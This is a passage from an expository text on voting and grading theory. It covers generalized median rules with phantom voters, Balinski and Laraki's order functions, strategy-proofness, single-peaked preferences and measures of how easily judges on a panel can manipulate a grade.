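If the judges have equal power, a quota can replace the list of winning coalitions. The quota is the number of yes votes that a grade needs. Under the median of three judges, every grade needs two yes votes. With both phantoms at Good, the grades up to Good need one, while Very good and Excellent need all three.

Each list of quotas or phantoms works only for panels of one size. Two phantoms chosen for three judges don't determine the rule for four, so a competition with panels of different sizes would need a separate list for each size. Jennings and colleagues replace these lists with a single function, the *grading curve*. For every share s between 0 and 1, g(s) is the grade that results when a share s of the judges report the top grade and the rest report the bottom one. The phantoms for a panel of n judges are then g(0), g(1/n), g(2/n) and so on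 up to g(1).

The curve also gives the result directly. To test a grade y, find the share of judges who reported y or better and look up that share on the curve. If the curve gives y or more, the grade passes, and the result is the highest grade that passes. (Jennings and colleagues also draw the curve the other way round, with the share of judges that each grade requires.)

Three curves show how this works for panels of four and five. The table leaves out the two phantoms at the ends of the scale because they cancel each other out.

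| Curve | Phantoms for four judges | Phantoms for five judges | Result for 1, 2, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject up to and including one half, Excellent above | 0, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 5, 5 | 2 |
| Reject below one half, Good at exactly one half, Excellent above | 0, 3, 5 | 0, 0, 5, 5 | 3 |
| Good for every share except 0 and 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 |

The first curve is the median rule that picks the lower middle grade on even panels. The second is the median with a phantom at Good, which takes effect only on even panels because an odd panel cannot split into equal halves. The third makes Good the standard grade for panels of every size.

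### Merging panels and staying away

If two panels grade the same wine and both arrive at Good, the organisers would expect Good again when they pool all the grades. A rule that always behaves like this is *consistent*. Some strategy-proof rules are not, such as the rule that returns the second-highest grade on every panel. Two panels of three that each report Excellent, Good and Poor both arrive at Good, but the six pooled grades include two Excellents, so the pooled result is Excellent. This happens because two votes for Excellent are always enough under this rule, although they make up two thirds of a panel of three and only one third of a panel of six.

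Jennings and colleagues prove that an anonymous strategy-proof rule is consistent exactly when it uses the same curve for panels of every size. Using the same curve ensures consistency because, when two panels merge, the share of judges reporting a given grade or better lies between the shares on the original panels. If both panels receive Good, for example, the combined share reporting Good or better is still large enough for Good, and the combined share reporting Very good or better is still too small for Very good.

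Judges may also choose whether to take part. A rule satisfies *participation* if a judge who attends and reports honestly never gets a result he likes less than the one he would have got by staying away. Voting theorists call a failure of this condition the no-show paradox, and it can happen under rules that are strategy-proof at every fixed panel size. Suppose a rule requires a majority for each grade on panels of up to six judges and unanimity on larger ones. Six judges with grades of 1, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 4 arrive at Very good. If a seventh judge joins and reports Excellent, the result drops to Poor, the lowest grade on the panel.

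Consistency prevents this if the rule can return every grade on panels of every size. Such a rule gives a panel of one judge whatever he reports, so adding a judge is the same as merging the panel with a second one whose result is his peak. By the reasoning about shares, the merged panel's result lies between the old result and that peak. Adding him therefore either moves the result towards his peak or leaves it unchanged. The converse fails, because the rule that returns the second-highest grade is inconsistent, yet no judge loses by taking part.

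Under the median, a single extra judge can still move the result from the bottom of the scale to the top. If 50 judges report Reject and 50 report Excellent, the lower middle grade is Reject. One more vote for Excellent changes the result to Excellent, and the same would happen with a million judges on each side. The curve for the median jumps from the bottom of the scale to the top at one half. Jennings and colleagues show that a small group of newcomers loses its influence as the rest of the panel multiplies, whatever the grades, exactly when the curve is continuous. Unless the curve is flat, this requires a continuous scale, because a curve limited to six values has to jump somewhere.

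### Evenly spaced phantoms

The simplest continuous curve is a straight line, g(s) = s on a scale from 0 to 1. With n judges, its phantoms are 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n, leaving out those at 0 and 1. Jennings and colleagues call this rule the *linear median*, and it is also known as the uniform median or the uniform phantom mechanism.

Under the linear median, three judges who vote 0, 0 and 1 have phantoms at 1/3 and 2/3. The five votes in order are 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the result is 1/3. The ordinary median would give 0 and the mean 1/3. Whenever all the votes are at the ends of the scale, the linear median equals the mean, which is the share of judges who voted 1. Jennings and colleagues call this property *proportionality* and prove that no other strategy-proof rule has it. The proof doesn't assume anonymity, and it is short because the results at extreme profiles determine a strategy-proof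 rule and proportionality specifies all of those results.

The linear median and the mean can differ when the votes are not all at the ends of the scale. Votes of 0.2, 0.2 and 1 have a mean of about 0.47, but their linear median, with phantoms at 1/3 and 2/3, is 1/3. If the third judge could vote higher than 1, he would raise the mean but not the median.

The median with evenly spaced phantoms is more closely connected to the mean as strategic judges would play it. If the earlier reports of 1, 2 and 5 on the scale from 0 to 5 are the judges' peaks and the panel uses the mean, the judge at 1 finds the result too high and reports 0, while the judge at 5 finds it too low and reports 5. The judge at 2 reports 1, which makes the mean exactly 2. No judge can then do better by changing only his own report. Evenly spaced phantoms for this panel lie at 5/3 and 10/3, and the median of 1, 5/3, 2, 10/3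 and 5 is also 2, with honest reports. For the panel of five, the equilibrium under the mean was 3, and the honest reports of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4 with phantoms at 1, 2, 3 and 4 also give 3.

Novikov (2026) explains this match in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, a survey that compares Western work on such rules with a Russian tradition in control theory. The Russian researchers called the problem active expertise and studied it with experts in place of voters. They start from any continuous procedure whose result rises strictly with the estimates and equals the common estimate when all the experts agree. They calculate its results when every expert reports either the lowest or the highest value on the scale, and use those results as phantoms. The median with these phantoms is strategy-proof, and it gives the same result for honest reports as the original procedure gives in a Nash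 equilibrium. The Russian school acknowledges that Moulin's theorem came first.

This holds for the mean because in equilibrium at most one judge reports a grade other than an end of the scale. If every judge reports an end of the scale, the mean is one of the evenly spaced phantoms. If one judge's peak lies between two neighbouring phantoms, as the peak at 2 lies between 5/3 and 10/3, he may be able to bring the mean exactly to his peak. Novikov reports that the Russian school calls such a judge a "dictator" on that interval.

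If judges are fully strategic, replacing the mean with the linear median therefore gives the same result, but it lets organisers see the judges' real peaks instead of a row of zeros and fives. The rule needs a numerical scale, however, because its phantoms can fall between grades. With three judges and six grades, they are at 5/3 and 10/3. Rounding them to Acceptable and Good keeps the rule strategy-proof, but changes the result for one Excellent and two Rejects from 5/3 to 2.

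## Why the median is singled out from the family

For five judges and six grades, there are 126 anonymous, efficient and strategy-proof rules, by Moulin's theorem. In 2007 Balinski and Laraki gave reasons to discard all but five of them, the order functions. Choosing the median, the middle one of those five, takes further arguments, some about majorities and others about how far the result lies from what the judges want.

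### From 126 rules to five

Balinski and Laraki prove that order functions are the only rules that are strategy-proof-in-grading, given their monotonicity condition, which requires the final grade to rise whenever every judge raises his grade. This condition excludes some of Moulin's strategy-proof rules, such as the median of three judges' grades and two phantoms at Good (3), which isn't an order function. Under that rule, reports of 1, 2 and 4 give 3, and if every judge raises his grade, to 2, 3 and 5, the result is still 3.

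Any phantom strictly inside the scale causes the same failure. Suppose αₖ, the result when k judges report 5 and the rest report 0, is some grade c between the two ends. Let k judges report c and the others c − 1. The result is c, because k judges are enough to raise it that far. Now let every judge go up one grade, so that k judges report c + 1 and the others c. The result stays at c, because k judges can't raise it any further. A strategy-proof rule that always responds when every judge raises their grade must therefore have all its phantoms at the ends of the scale, and if it is also anonymous, it is an order function. Jennings and colleagues prove that responsiveness and having all phantoms at the ends are also equivalent when judges have unequal power.

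Organisers who want to depart from Good only by consensus can accept giving two wines the same grade even when every judge thinks the second is better. This seems odd, but each wine has judges on both sides of Good. Whether the final grade should always reflect a preference that every judge shares depends on the purpose of the grade, not on strategy-proofness.

### A grade that somebody gave

Balinski and Laraki also derive the order functions from conditions that don't involve strategy. One condition is that the final grade must be one of the grades the judges gave. The mean fails this condition, and so does the median with two phantoms at 3, which returns 3 when the judges give grades of 1, 2 and 5.

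On a continuous scale, only order functions meet this condition. If all the reports are different and the rule returns the second highest, it must keep returning the second highest as the reports move up or down without crossing. Switching to the third highest would make the result jump across the gap between the two, and Balinski and Laraki assume that a small change in the grades makes only a small change in the result.

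This proof relies on small changes in a grade, so it doesn't work on a scale of six grades. The result itself also fails there, because with four judges, the rule that picks the middle grade nearer to the mean always returns a reported grade but is not an order function. That rule isn't strategy-proof, and the result holds again if strategy-proofness is required. If k judges report 5 and the rest report 0, a rule that returns a reported grade must give 0 or 5, so every phantom is 0 or 5 and the rule is an order function.

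### Relabelling the scale

Suppose candidate A receives Good from all three judges, while candidate B receives Acceptable, Acceptable and Excellent. If Acceptable counts as 2 and Good as 3, which candidate has the higher mean depends on the number the organisers choose for Excellent.

| Number for Excellent | A's mean | B's mean | Higher mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 3 | 2.83 | A |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | Tie |
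| 6 | 3 | 3.33 | B |

All three numbers are above 4, the number for Very good, so they all preserve the order of the grades. The judges said nothing that favours one number over another. The medians are Good for A and Acceptable for B in every row.

Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, make the same point about measurements. If it is arbitrary whether experts describe the severity of an earthquake on a linear or a logarithmic scale, the average of their estimates has no meaning apart from that choice. Estimates of 10, 100 and 10,000 units have a mean of 3,370, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives about 215. The median is 100 either way. Averages of temperatures don't have this problem. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ only in their zero point and the size of a degree, so averaging before or after converting gives the same answer.

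Balinski and Laraki turn this into a condition. For every continuous relabelling of the grades that keeps their order, relabelling the grades before applying the rule must give the same result as applying the rule and then relabelling its result. They prove that only order functions satisfy this condition. Suppose that a rule's result lies between two neighbouring reports. A relabelling can stretch the scale between those reports so that the result moves but every report stays where it is. Since the reports are unchanged, the rule still returns the old result, which violates the condition. The result must therefore be one of the reports, and the previous argument applies.

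Jennings and colleagues point out that this condition rules nothing out on a finite scale, because the only way to map six ordered grades onto themselves without changing their order is to leave them all alone. A phantom at Good stays at Good whatever number the organisers attach to the word. Relabelling therefore counts against the mean, which needs numbers, and against phantoms at places such as 5/3, but not against a phantom at a named grade.

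The median still depends on the judges meaning the same thing by each grade. Suppose A again receives three Goods, while candidate C receives Acceptable, Acceptable and Very good, so that A is ahead. Now translate each judge's words into a common standard:

- Judge 1's Good and Acceptable become Acceptable and Poor.
- Judge 2's Good and Acceptable become Very good and Good.
- Judge 3's Good becomes Acceptable, and his Very good stays as it is.

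A's grades are now Acceptable, Very good and Acceptable, while C's are Poor, Good and Very good. C is now ahead, with a median of Good to A's Acceptable, although each judge still ranks the two candidates as before. Balinski and Laraki prove that under any rule that meets their axioms, relabelling each judge's scale separately can change how candidates compare. They regard this as a form of Arrow's impossibility theorem about combining rankings.

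### Majorities

A panel of five judges has five order functions, from the highest report to the lowest. One way to choose among them is to require that the rule treat upward and downward disagreement alike. The second-highest rule fails this requirement. If two judges report Very good and three report Good, it returns Very good, the grade reported by the two. If the groups swap grades, it still returns Very good, which is now the grade reported by the three. Dietrich and List call a rule *pairwise neutral* if it doesn't matter which group holds which opinion. With an odd number of judges, the median is the only order function with this property. With an even number, no order function has it, because the groups can be equal in size and the rule must then favour the higher or the lower grade.

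Galton made the best-known argument for the median in "One Vote, One Value", a short paper published in *Nature* on 28 February 1907. According to *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, he was thinking of juries that assess damages and committees that decide on a sum of money, where each member should have equal authority. If five jurors want to award 100, 200, 300, 400 and 5,000 pounds, the average is 1,200, which four of them think is far too high. Galton complained, in a phrase quoted in *Statistical Investigations*, that the average gives power to "cranks" in proportion to their crankiness.

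Galton argued that every estimate except the middle one is either too high for a majority or too low for a majority. In the panel with peaks at Poor, Acceptable, Good, Very good and Very good, judges 1, 2 and 3 think Very good is too high, and judges 3, 4 and 5 think Acceptable is too low. Judges 1 and 2 think Good is too high, and judges 4 and 5 think it is too low, so no majority wants to move it either way.

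The other order functions can overrule a majority even when all its members give the same grade. If three judges report Acceptable and two report Very good, the second-highest rule returns Very good. Balinski and Laraki prove that an aggregation function always returns a grade given by a majority if and only if it returns the middle grade on an odd panel and stays between the two middle grades on an even one.

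Black's theorem, that a majority prefers the median to any other grade, restates Galton's argument in terms of voting. The judges with peaks at or below the median all prefer it to any higher grade, and they are a majority. The same reasoning applies to lower grades. As Vlek notes, at most one option can beat every other, since two such options would have to beat each other. On an odd panel, the median is therefore the only grade that beats every other by majority vote.

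Black's theorem applies to a single scale, and Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) point out in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that it does not extend to elections in which candidates differ in more than one dimension. They give conditions under which the mean voter's favourite is unbeatable in such elections if a challenger needs 64% of the vote. Black's theorem therefore does not support the median when a panel votes on a wine's aroma and taste as a single package.

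On an even panel, Galton's and Black's arguments both allow any grade from the lower middle to the upper middle. Balinski and Laraki choose the lower middle grade because they want to reward agreement. If all of A's grades lie strictly between B's two middle grades, they want A to finish higher. Suppose A receives four Goods and B receives Poor, Acceptable, Very good and Excellent. A finishes higher on the lower middle grade, with Good against Acceptable, but B finishes higher on the upper middle grade, with Very good against Good. Organisers who would rather reward enthusiasm from some of the judges could reasonably prefer the upper middle grade.

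### Least total distance

The median also minimises the total distance between the result and the judges' peaks. For the peaks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, the total distance from the median, 3, is 5. The total is 6 from either 2 or 4, and 5.2 from the mean, 2.8.

This holds in general because moving the result up one grade brings it closer to every judge whose peak is at the higher grade or above, and takes it further from every other judge by the same amount. The total distance therefore falls only if more than half the judges are in the first group, so it is smallest at the median. The size of the gap between grades doesn't affect this argument, so the median minimises the total whatever numbers the organisers put on the grades. With four judges at 1, 2, 4 and 5, the total is 6 anywhere from 2 to 4, so both middle grades do equally well.

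Balinski and Laraki interpret the total as the judges' combined discontent. This requires that all judges measure discontent on the same scale, and that the step from Good to Excellent bothers a judge exactly as much as the steps from Good to Very good and from Very good to Excellent together. If judge 5 cares ten times as much as anybody else, total discontent is lowest at his peak. An anonymous rule can't take account of this, and any rule that did would give every judge a reason to claim that he cares a great deal.

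### Robustness without strategy

*Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (Nakada and Yoshimura, 2026) reaches the median without assuming strategy-proofness. The organisers see only the judges' peaks, and many sets of single-peaked preferences fit the same peaks. The paper lets a rule return several grades and calls it *peak-robust* if the returned grades include every grade that would beat one of them in a majority vote under at least one of those sets of preferences.

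This requirement is severe. Suppose that a rule returns both Good and Very good for the panel of five. Judges 1, 2 and 3 might prefer Reject to Very good, since the two grades are on opposite sides of their peaks, so the rule must also return Reject. Judges 3, 4 and 5 might prefer Excellent to Reject, so it must return Excellent too. Repeating this argument shows that the rule must return the whole scale. Returning only the median meets the requirement, because no grade can beat the median whatever the preferences are.

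A rule that returns one grade for an odd panel is therefore peak-robust only if that grade is the median. To deal with rules that return several grades, Nakada and Yoshimura add efficiency and *tail invariance*. Tail invariance means that two panels must get the same result if their peaks match once the lowest and highest are removed. They state that the median is the only rule with all three properties on any odd panel.

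The theorem is correct for three judges, but it has exceptions on larger panels. One is the rule for five judges that returns the whole scale when the peaks are 0, 0, 3, 5 and 5, and the median otherwise. This rule has all three properties. It is efficient because some judge would object to any move from one grade to another. In the special case no grade is left out, so none can beat a returned grade. The third property holds because no other panel has 0, 3 and 5 as its three inner peaks, since its lowest peak would have to be 0 and its highest 5. A grading panel can ignore such exceptions because it needs a single grade, and peak-robustness alone then singles out the median.

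Strategy-proofness and peak-robustness do not imply each other. The median with both phantoms at Good is strategy-proof but not peak-robust. If the peaks are 0, 0 and 5, it returns 3, although two of the three judges want 0. Another rule, for four judges, returns the upper middle grade when the two middle grades are neighbours and the lower one otherwise. It is peak-robust, efficient and tail-invariant, but not strategy-proof. With peaks at 1, 2, 4 and 4 it returns 2, and a judge whose peak is 4 can raise this to 3 by reporting 3.

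Tail invariance was partly inspired by the trimmed mean, which also disregards the exact position of the extremes but is not peak-robust. With peaks at 2, 2, 2, 4 and 5, dropping one at each end leaves a mean of about 2.67, although three judges want exactly 2. Balinski and Laraki go further and require that dropping the highest and lowest grades never change the result. Applying this twice to a panel of five leaves only the middle grade.

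### When there is a right answer

In all of these arguments, the grades are wishes or opinions that the panel has to reconcile. If a candidate has a true grade that the judges are trying to find, the case for the median requires a different argument. Dietrich and List provide one by extending Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about yes-or-no verdicts. They assume that the judges err independently and have the same chances of error, and that each judge has a less than even chance of grading too high and a less than even chance of grading too low. The probability that the median is exactly right then rises with the size of the panel and approaches certainty.

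For example, suppose each judge is right 40% of the time, too high 30% and too low 30%. The median is wrong only if a majority of judges err in the same direction. It is right about 57% of the time with three judges, 67% with five and more than 96% with 25.

Independence is the least plausible assumption, since judges on the same panel share training, information and circumstances. Dietrich and List therefore allow for situations that mislead all the judges at once. If judges merely tend to be competent across situations, larger panels are still more accurate, but their accuracy usually levels off below certainty.

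A shared bias can make another order function the better choice. If each judge is too high 60% of the time, right 10% of the time and too low 30% of the time, the median of a large panel will almost certainly be too high. With the grades arranged from lowest to highest, the one 35% of the way up will almost certainly be the true grade. Dietrich and List cite a 2025 result by Kilinc that generalises this. To choose the right order function, the organisers have to know the direction and approximate size of the bias beforehand.

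The mean can also be the better estimator. When careful observers' errors follow a bell curve, a large panel needs about 157 observers for its median to be as precise as the mean of 100. The mean did better in Galton's best-known example too. In 1907 he reported that about 800 visitors to an agricultural fair had guessed the weight of an ox, with a median guess of 1,207 pounds against a true weight of 1,198. *Revisiting Francis Galton’s Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) corrected some errors in the data and found that the mean matched the true weight exactly. One competition is weak evidence, and a single joke entry of a million pounds would have raised the mean by about 1,250 pounds while barely moving the median. On a six-grade scale, no judge can be more than five steps out, so protection against wild guesses matters much less.

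### What the median leaves out

The median depends on how many judges are on each side of a grade, but not on how far away they are. Reports of 0, 0, 3, 3 and 3 have a median of 3 (Good), and so do reports of 3, 3, 3, 5 and 5, although two judges would reject the candidate in the first case and two think the candidate excellent in the second. The means are 1.8 and 3.8.

The mean is also steadier than the median when a panel is evenly split between the ends of the scale. If four judges have reported 0, 0, 5 and 5, a fifth judge's grade becomes the median, but the mean can only fall between 2 and 3.

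People who think that large misses matter more than small ones often add up squared distances. One judge whose peak is four steps from the grade then counts as much as 16 judges whose peaks are one step away. The mean minimises this total, but it isn't strategy-proof. Jennings and colleagues prove that for every power of the distance above 1, exactly one anonymous rule always minimises the total, and that rule isn't strategy-proof. No strategy-proof rule is best for every set of peaks, so they look for the one that does best on average.

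For squared distance, if the judges' peaks are independent and spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1, the best anonymous strategy-proof rule that can return every grade is the linear median, whose phantoms are evenly spaced.

The phantom αₖ decides the result when k judges have peaks above it and n − k have peaks below. Under squared distance, the best result given only that information is the expected mean of the peaks. If the phantom is at x, the peaks above it average (1 + x)/2 and those below it average x/2. With a share s = k/n of the judges above, the expected mean is s(1 + x)/2 + (1 − s)x/2 = (s + x)/2. This equals x only when x = s, so the phantoms belong at 1/n, 2/n and so on. Under plain distance, raising the phantom reduces the expected distance to the peaks whenever more than half the judges are above it, and lowering it does so whenever fewer than half are. This pushes every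 phantom to an end of the scale and produces the ordinary median.

For three judges with evenly spread peaks, the average totals are as follows.

| Rule | Total distance | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| Linear median | 0.556 | 0.185 |
| Mean of the honest peaks | 0.583 | 0.167 |

The median does 10% better than the linear median on plain distance and 8% worse on squared distance. The mean achieves 0.167 only if the judges grade honestly. If they grade strategically and reach equilibrium, the mean gives the same result as the linear median, and so the same 0.185.

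The linear median also has the smallest worst case for squared distance. With peaks at 0, 0 and 1, the squared distances add up to 1 under the median and 2/3 under the linear median.

For three judges with evenly spread peaks, the best phantoms are at 0.2 and 0.8 if the distance is raised to the power 1.5, at 1/3 and 2/3 if it is squared, and at about 0.41 and 0.59 if it is cubed. Higher powers give large misses more weight, which moves the phantoms towards the middle of the scale. As the power falls towards 1, the phantoms move to the ends and the rule approaches the median.

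The best phantoms for squared distance also depend on where peaks usually fall. If high peaks are more common, with a density proportional to the grade, the phantom for an evenly divided panel moves from 0.5 to about 0.62. Organisers therefore need to know how peaks are usually distributed, and they need a scale whose numbers reflect real distances. They may have both for a budget in pounds, but with grades from Reject to Excellent, changing the number assigned to Excellent changes the squared distances and so the best phantoms. The median still has the least total distance after such a change.

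## What happens when preferences are not single-peaked

A university department has one post to fill and will offer it to an applicant whose final grade is Good or better. Judge 5 wants to appoint an excellent applicant or nobody. He likes Excellent best, then Reject, then Poor and Acceptable, then Very good. Reject, Poor and Acceptable all leave the post unfilled. He likes Good least because it means appointing the weakest person the department would accept. The other four judges report Poor, Acceptable, Good and Very good.

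If judge 5 reports his peak, the grades are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the median is Good, the worst result for him. If he reports Reject, the grades are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the median is Acceptable. The post stays open, so he gains by misreporting.

The proof that the median is strategy-proof fails at the one step that uses single-peakedness. Judge 5 can still only leave the result at Good or lower it. Of these results, Good is the closest to his peak, but he likes it least.

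### How much of the assumption each rule needs

Under the median of five, each of the 688 rankings that are not single-peaked gives a judge a reason to lie in some situation. A judge with such a ranking prefers some grade a to a grade b that lies between a and his peak. Suppose two of the other judges report a and two report b. If he reports his peak, the median is b, but if he reports a, the median is a.

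Other rules need less, and in *Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-Proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes*, Barberà, Massó and Neme (1999) worked out exactly how much each rule in Moulin's family needs. Their answer depends on which results remain possible once a judge has reported his peak. Suppose the rule can return every grade, so that only the phantoms α₁ to αₙ₋₁ matter. If all the other judges report Reject, the result is the lower of his report and α₁. If they all report Excellent, it is the higher of his report and αₙ₋₁. The possible results therefore run from α₁ to αₙ₋₁, extended if necessary to include his peak.

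Barberà and colleagues prove that the rule is strategy-proof exactly when every judge prefers each open grade to any grade further from his peak on the same side. He can rank grades that are not open in any order among themselves. (The proof assumes that a judge may have his peak at any grade and that every judge has some influence at every step of the scale.)

The median has phantoms at both ends of the scale, so every grade is open and the condition requires fully single-peaked preferences. The rule that returns the highest report has all its phantoms at Excellent, so a judge whose peak is Good leaves open only Good, Very good and Excellent. He must prefer them in that order, but he can rank the three lower grades anywhere below Good, because he can always prevent them. This permits 60 rankings with a peak at Good, compared with 10 under the median. Across all peaks, it permits 326 of the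 720 rankings.

If all the phantoms are at Good, the result is Good unless every judge grades above it or every judge grades below it. A judge whose peak is Good always gets it, so all 120 rankings that put Good first are safe. A judge whose peak is Excellent has a safe ranking if he prefers Excellent to Very good, Very good to Good, and Good to everything lower. The order of the three lowest grades doesn't matter for him. In total, 208 rankings are safe under this rule.

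A judge can still gain by lying even if his preference is single-peaked among the open grades. Barberà and colleagues show this with an example of two judges and four grades, and judge 5 can serve as a similar example on the six-grade scale. Suppose he sits with one colleague, and the organisers add a single phantom at Good. If he honestly reports his peak, Excellent, the open grades are Good, Very good and Excellent, and he prefers the higher ones. But if his colleague reports Reject, his honest report gives Good, while a report of Reject gives Reject, which he prefers to Good and which his honest report rules out. Serizawa's earlier condition missed such cases.

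When judges have unequal power, a judge may have no say at some steps of the scale. Suppose the chair alone decides whether a candidate reaches Acceptable, and every higher grade needs the support of the chair and at least one colleague. An ordinary judge can then move the result only between Acceptable and Excellent. If his peak is Excellent, he must prefer Very good to Good and Good to Acceptable for the rule to remain strategy-proof, but he can rank Reject and Poor anywhere below Excellent.

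Organisers who want to be free to choose any rule in the family have to assume that every preference is single-peaked. *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains* (Bhattacharya and Pramanik, 2026) shows that if the highest-report rule and the lowest-report rule are both strategy-proof, and judges may have their peaks at any grade, then every permitted preference is single-peaked. With six grades, each of these rules allows 326 rankings, and only the 32 single-peaked rankings are allowed by both.

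The proof gives an example of a judge who gains by lying. Judge 5's peak is Excellent, but he prefers Reject to Good, which lies between them. Under the lowest-report rule, when all his colleagues report Good, the result is Good if he truthfully reports Excellent, but he can get Reject by reporting it. Under the highest-report rule, a judge whose peak is Reject but who prefers Excellent to Good can gain by lying in the same way.

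All these results start from a given rule, and Barberà and colleagues left open whether some form of single-peakedness is necessary for any reasonable strategy-proof rule to exist. In a 2023 paper cited by Nakada and Yoshimura, Chatterji and Zeng came close to an answer by showing that the sets of preferences for which strategy-proof rules depend only on peaks are essentially single-peaked. The majority argument for the median holds more widely. In 2011, Barberà and Moreno described top monotonicity, a condition weaker than single-peakedness under which some option still beats every other by majority vote and is still a median peak. A panel whose preferences meet only that condition can defend the median as the majority's choice but can't promise that nobody gains by lying.

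### Judges with no single favourite

Preferences depart less from single-peakedness when a judge is indifferent between Good and Very good, or doesn't care about the result at all. Like the partly indifferent judges that Dummett and Farquharson allowed, such judges can lie to help others without making the result worse for themselves.

Suppose judge 3 is indifferent among all the grades and abstains, and the other four judges have peaks at Poor, Acceptable, Very good and Very good. The lower of their two middle grades is Acceptable. If judge 3 instead reports Very good as a favour to judge 4, the median of the five grades is Very good.

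De, Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference*, ask which rules prevent this. They study a continuous scale and at least three people, each of whom is either single-peaked or completely indifferent. They require that no individual or pair can misreport so that one of them gains and neither loses. The only rules that meet this condition and can return every point on the scale have a fixed target. The result is the target if it lies between the lowest and highest peaks, and otherwise the nearest peak. A separate default applies if everybody is indifferent.

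With the target at Good, this rule is the median rule with every phantom at Good. It works because an indifferent judge cannot help the others by changing his vote. If the other peaks lie on both sides of Good, his vote changes nothing. If they are all above Good, he can only pull the result down towards Good, which every judge with a preference dislikes. The drawback is that a panel with four peaks at Excellent and one at Reject gets Good.

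A judge who likes several neighbouring grades equally could report all of them. In *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain*, Lederer (2025) extends the median to such reports by counting each judge's range as two votes, one at each end. If three judges report Poor to Acceptable, Good, and Good to Excellent, the votes are 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 5, and their median is Good. This rule is strategy-proof if each judge's range contains exactly his favourite grades and he never likes a grade more for being further from them. But no one has found a simple formula that describes all the strategy-proof rules in this setting, as Moulin did for single-peaked preferences.

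### Judges who only want the grade higher or lower

If a judge always prefers a higher grade, perhaps to help a compatriot, then reporting Excellent is honest, so strategy-proofness does not limit him. His influence depends on whether his vote can change the result.

In the panel with grades of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, only the judges who gave 1, 2 and 3 can raise the median, because the other two grades are already above it. A judge can therefore raise the median only if he thinks the candidate deserves the median grade or less, and only by reporting a higher grade than he believes in.

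This explains the scores that Balinski and Laraki's measure gives to order functions. When the result is the kth highest of n different grades, the n − k + 1 judges at or below it can raise it, and the k judges at or above it can lower it. The total is n + 1 because only the judge whose grade is the result is in both groups. With the mean, every judge can be in both, for a total of 2n. Balinski and Laraki prove that every continuous aggregation function sometimes gives at least one judge both powers, and that only order functions never give both to more than one judge.

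The total is the same for every order function, so it gives no reason to prefer the median. Balinski and Laraki therefore add the judges' aims. Suppose that each judge wants to raise the grade with probability λ and to lower it with probability 1 − λ. The expected share of judges who can move the result in the direction they want is then

[λ(n − k + 1) + (1 − λ)k] / n.

The organisers don't know λ, so they consider its worst value. The expression is a weighted average of two numbers, so it is largest when all the weight is on the larger number. The worst case is therefore a panel whose members all want to push in the direction the rule makes easier.

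| Rule | Judges who can raise the result | Judges who can lower it | Total | Worst-case share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest grade | 5 | 1 | 6 | 100% |
| Second highest | 4 | 2 | 6 | 80% |
| Median | 3 | 3 | 6 | 60% |
| Second lowest | 2 | 4 | 6 | 80% |
| Lowest grade | 1 | 5 | 6 | 100% |
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 10 | 100% |

The median has the lowest worst case because its two groups are equal in size, so neither direction is easier. With four judges, both middle positions give 75%.

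This argument depends on not knowing which way the judges lean. If they are as likely to push up as down, every order function for five judges gives 60%. If the organisers know that every judge wants to push candidates up, the lowest grade is the best rule by this measure, since only one judge can raise it. However, one hostile judge can then pull any candidate's grade down.

The measure also counts judges regardless of how far each can move the result. On an evenly split panel, one judge can move the median much further than the mean. A panel that worries more about one large swing than many small ones would not rank the rules in this order.

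### Which preferences give a judge a reason to lie

Organisers may expect most judges, but not all, to have single-peaked preferences. For this case, Arribillaga and Massó (2016), in *Comparing generalized median voter schemes according to their manipulability*, identify for each rule the set of preferences with which a judge could gain by lying in at least one situation. They call one rule more manipulable than another if its set contains the other's and is larger.

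For unanimous rules on a continuous scale, comparing how manipulable two rules are requires only the lowest and highest of each rule's phantoms α₁ to αₙ₋₁. If the range between one rule's lowest and highest phantoms contains the other's, the first rule is at least as manipulable. A wider range leaves more grades possible as the final grade after a judge reports, so his preference has to be single-peaked over more of the scale.

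The median's phantoms span the whole scale, so no anonymous rule in Moulin's family is more manipulable than the median. The same is true of every other order function except the highest and lowest grades, which are less manipulable. No unanimous rule in the family is less manipulable than those with all their phantoms at one grade. On six grades, 61 of the 126 rules for five judges tie with the median, because moving the lowest phantom from Reject to Poor or the highest from Excellent to Very good does not change how manipulable a rule is. A judge who already has to prefer Poor to Reject faces no further condition on Reject.

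Rules with a narrow span score well because they take power away from the judges, and a constant rule scores best of all.

### How much a judge must know to lie safely

Arribillaga and Massó's measure records only whether a judge could gain by lying in some situation, and judge 5 may not know that he is in such a situation. His report of Reject helped him because his colleagues had reported Poor, Acceptable, Good and Very good. If the two who reported Good and Very good had both reported Excellent instead, an honest report would have produced Excellent, his favourite, and the lie would have produced Acceptable.

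*Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (Yoshimura, 2026) measures how much a judge must know to rule out such an accident, an idea from *It's Not All Black and White* (Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao, 2025). The judge knows the reports of some colleagues and nothing about the rest. A lie is *safe* if it never gives him a worse result than honesty, whatever the unknown reports are, and sometimes gives him a better one. The measure is the smallest number of known reports that can make a safe lie possible, so a higher number means the rule is more resistant to manipulation.

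For generalized medians that are anonymous and unanimous, Yoshimura proves that this number is

1 + min(ℓ, r),

where ℓ and r are the numbers of phantoms at the bottom and top of the scale, out of the n − 1 that matter. The median of five has two at each end, so the number is 3.

For example, suppose judge 5 knows only that judges 1 and 2 have reported Poor and Acceptable. The other two might both report Excellent. His honest report of Excellent would then make the median Excellent, and any other report would change it, so no lie is safe. The same is true whichever two reports he knows, because the other two judges could always report grades that make his vote the median.

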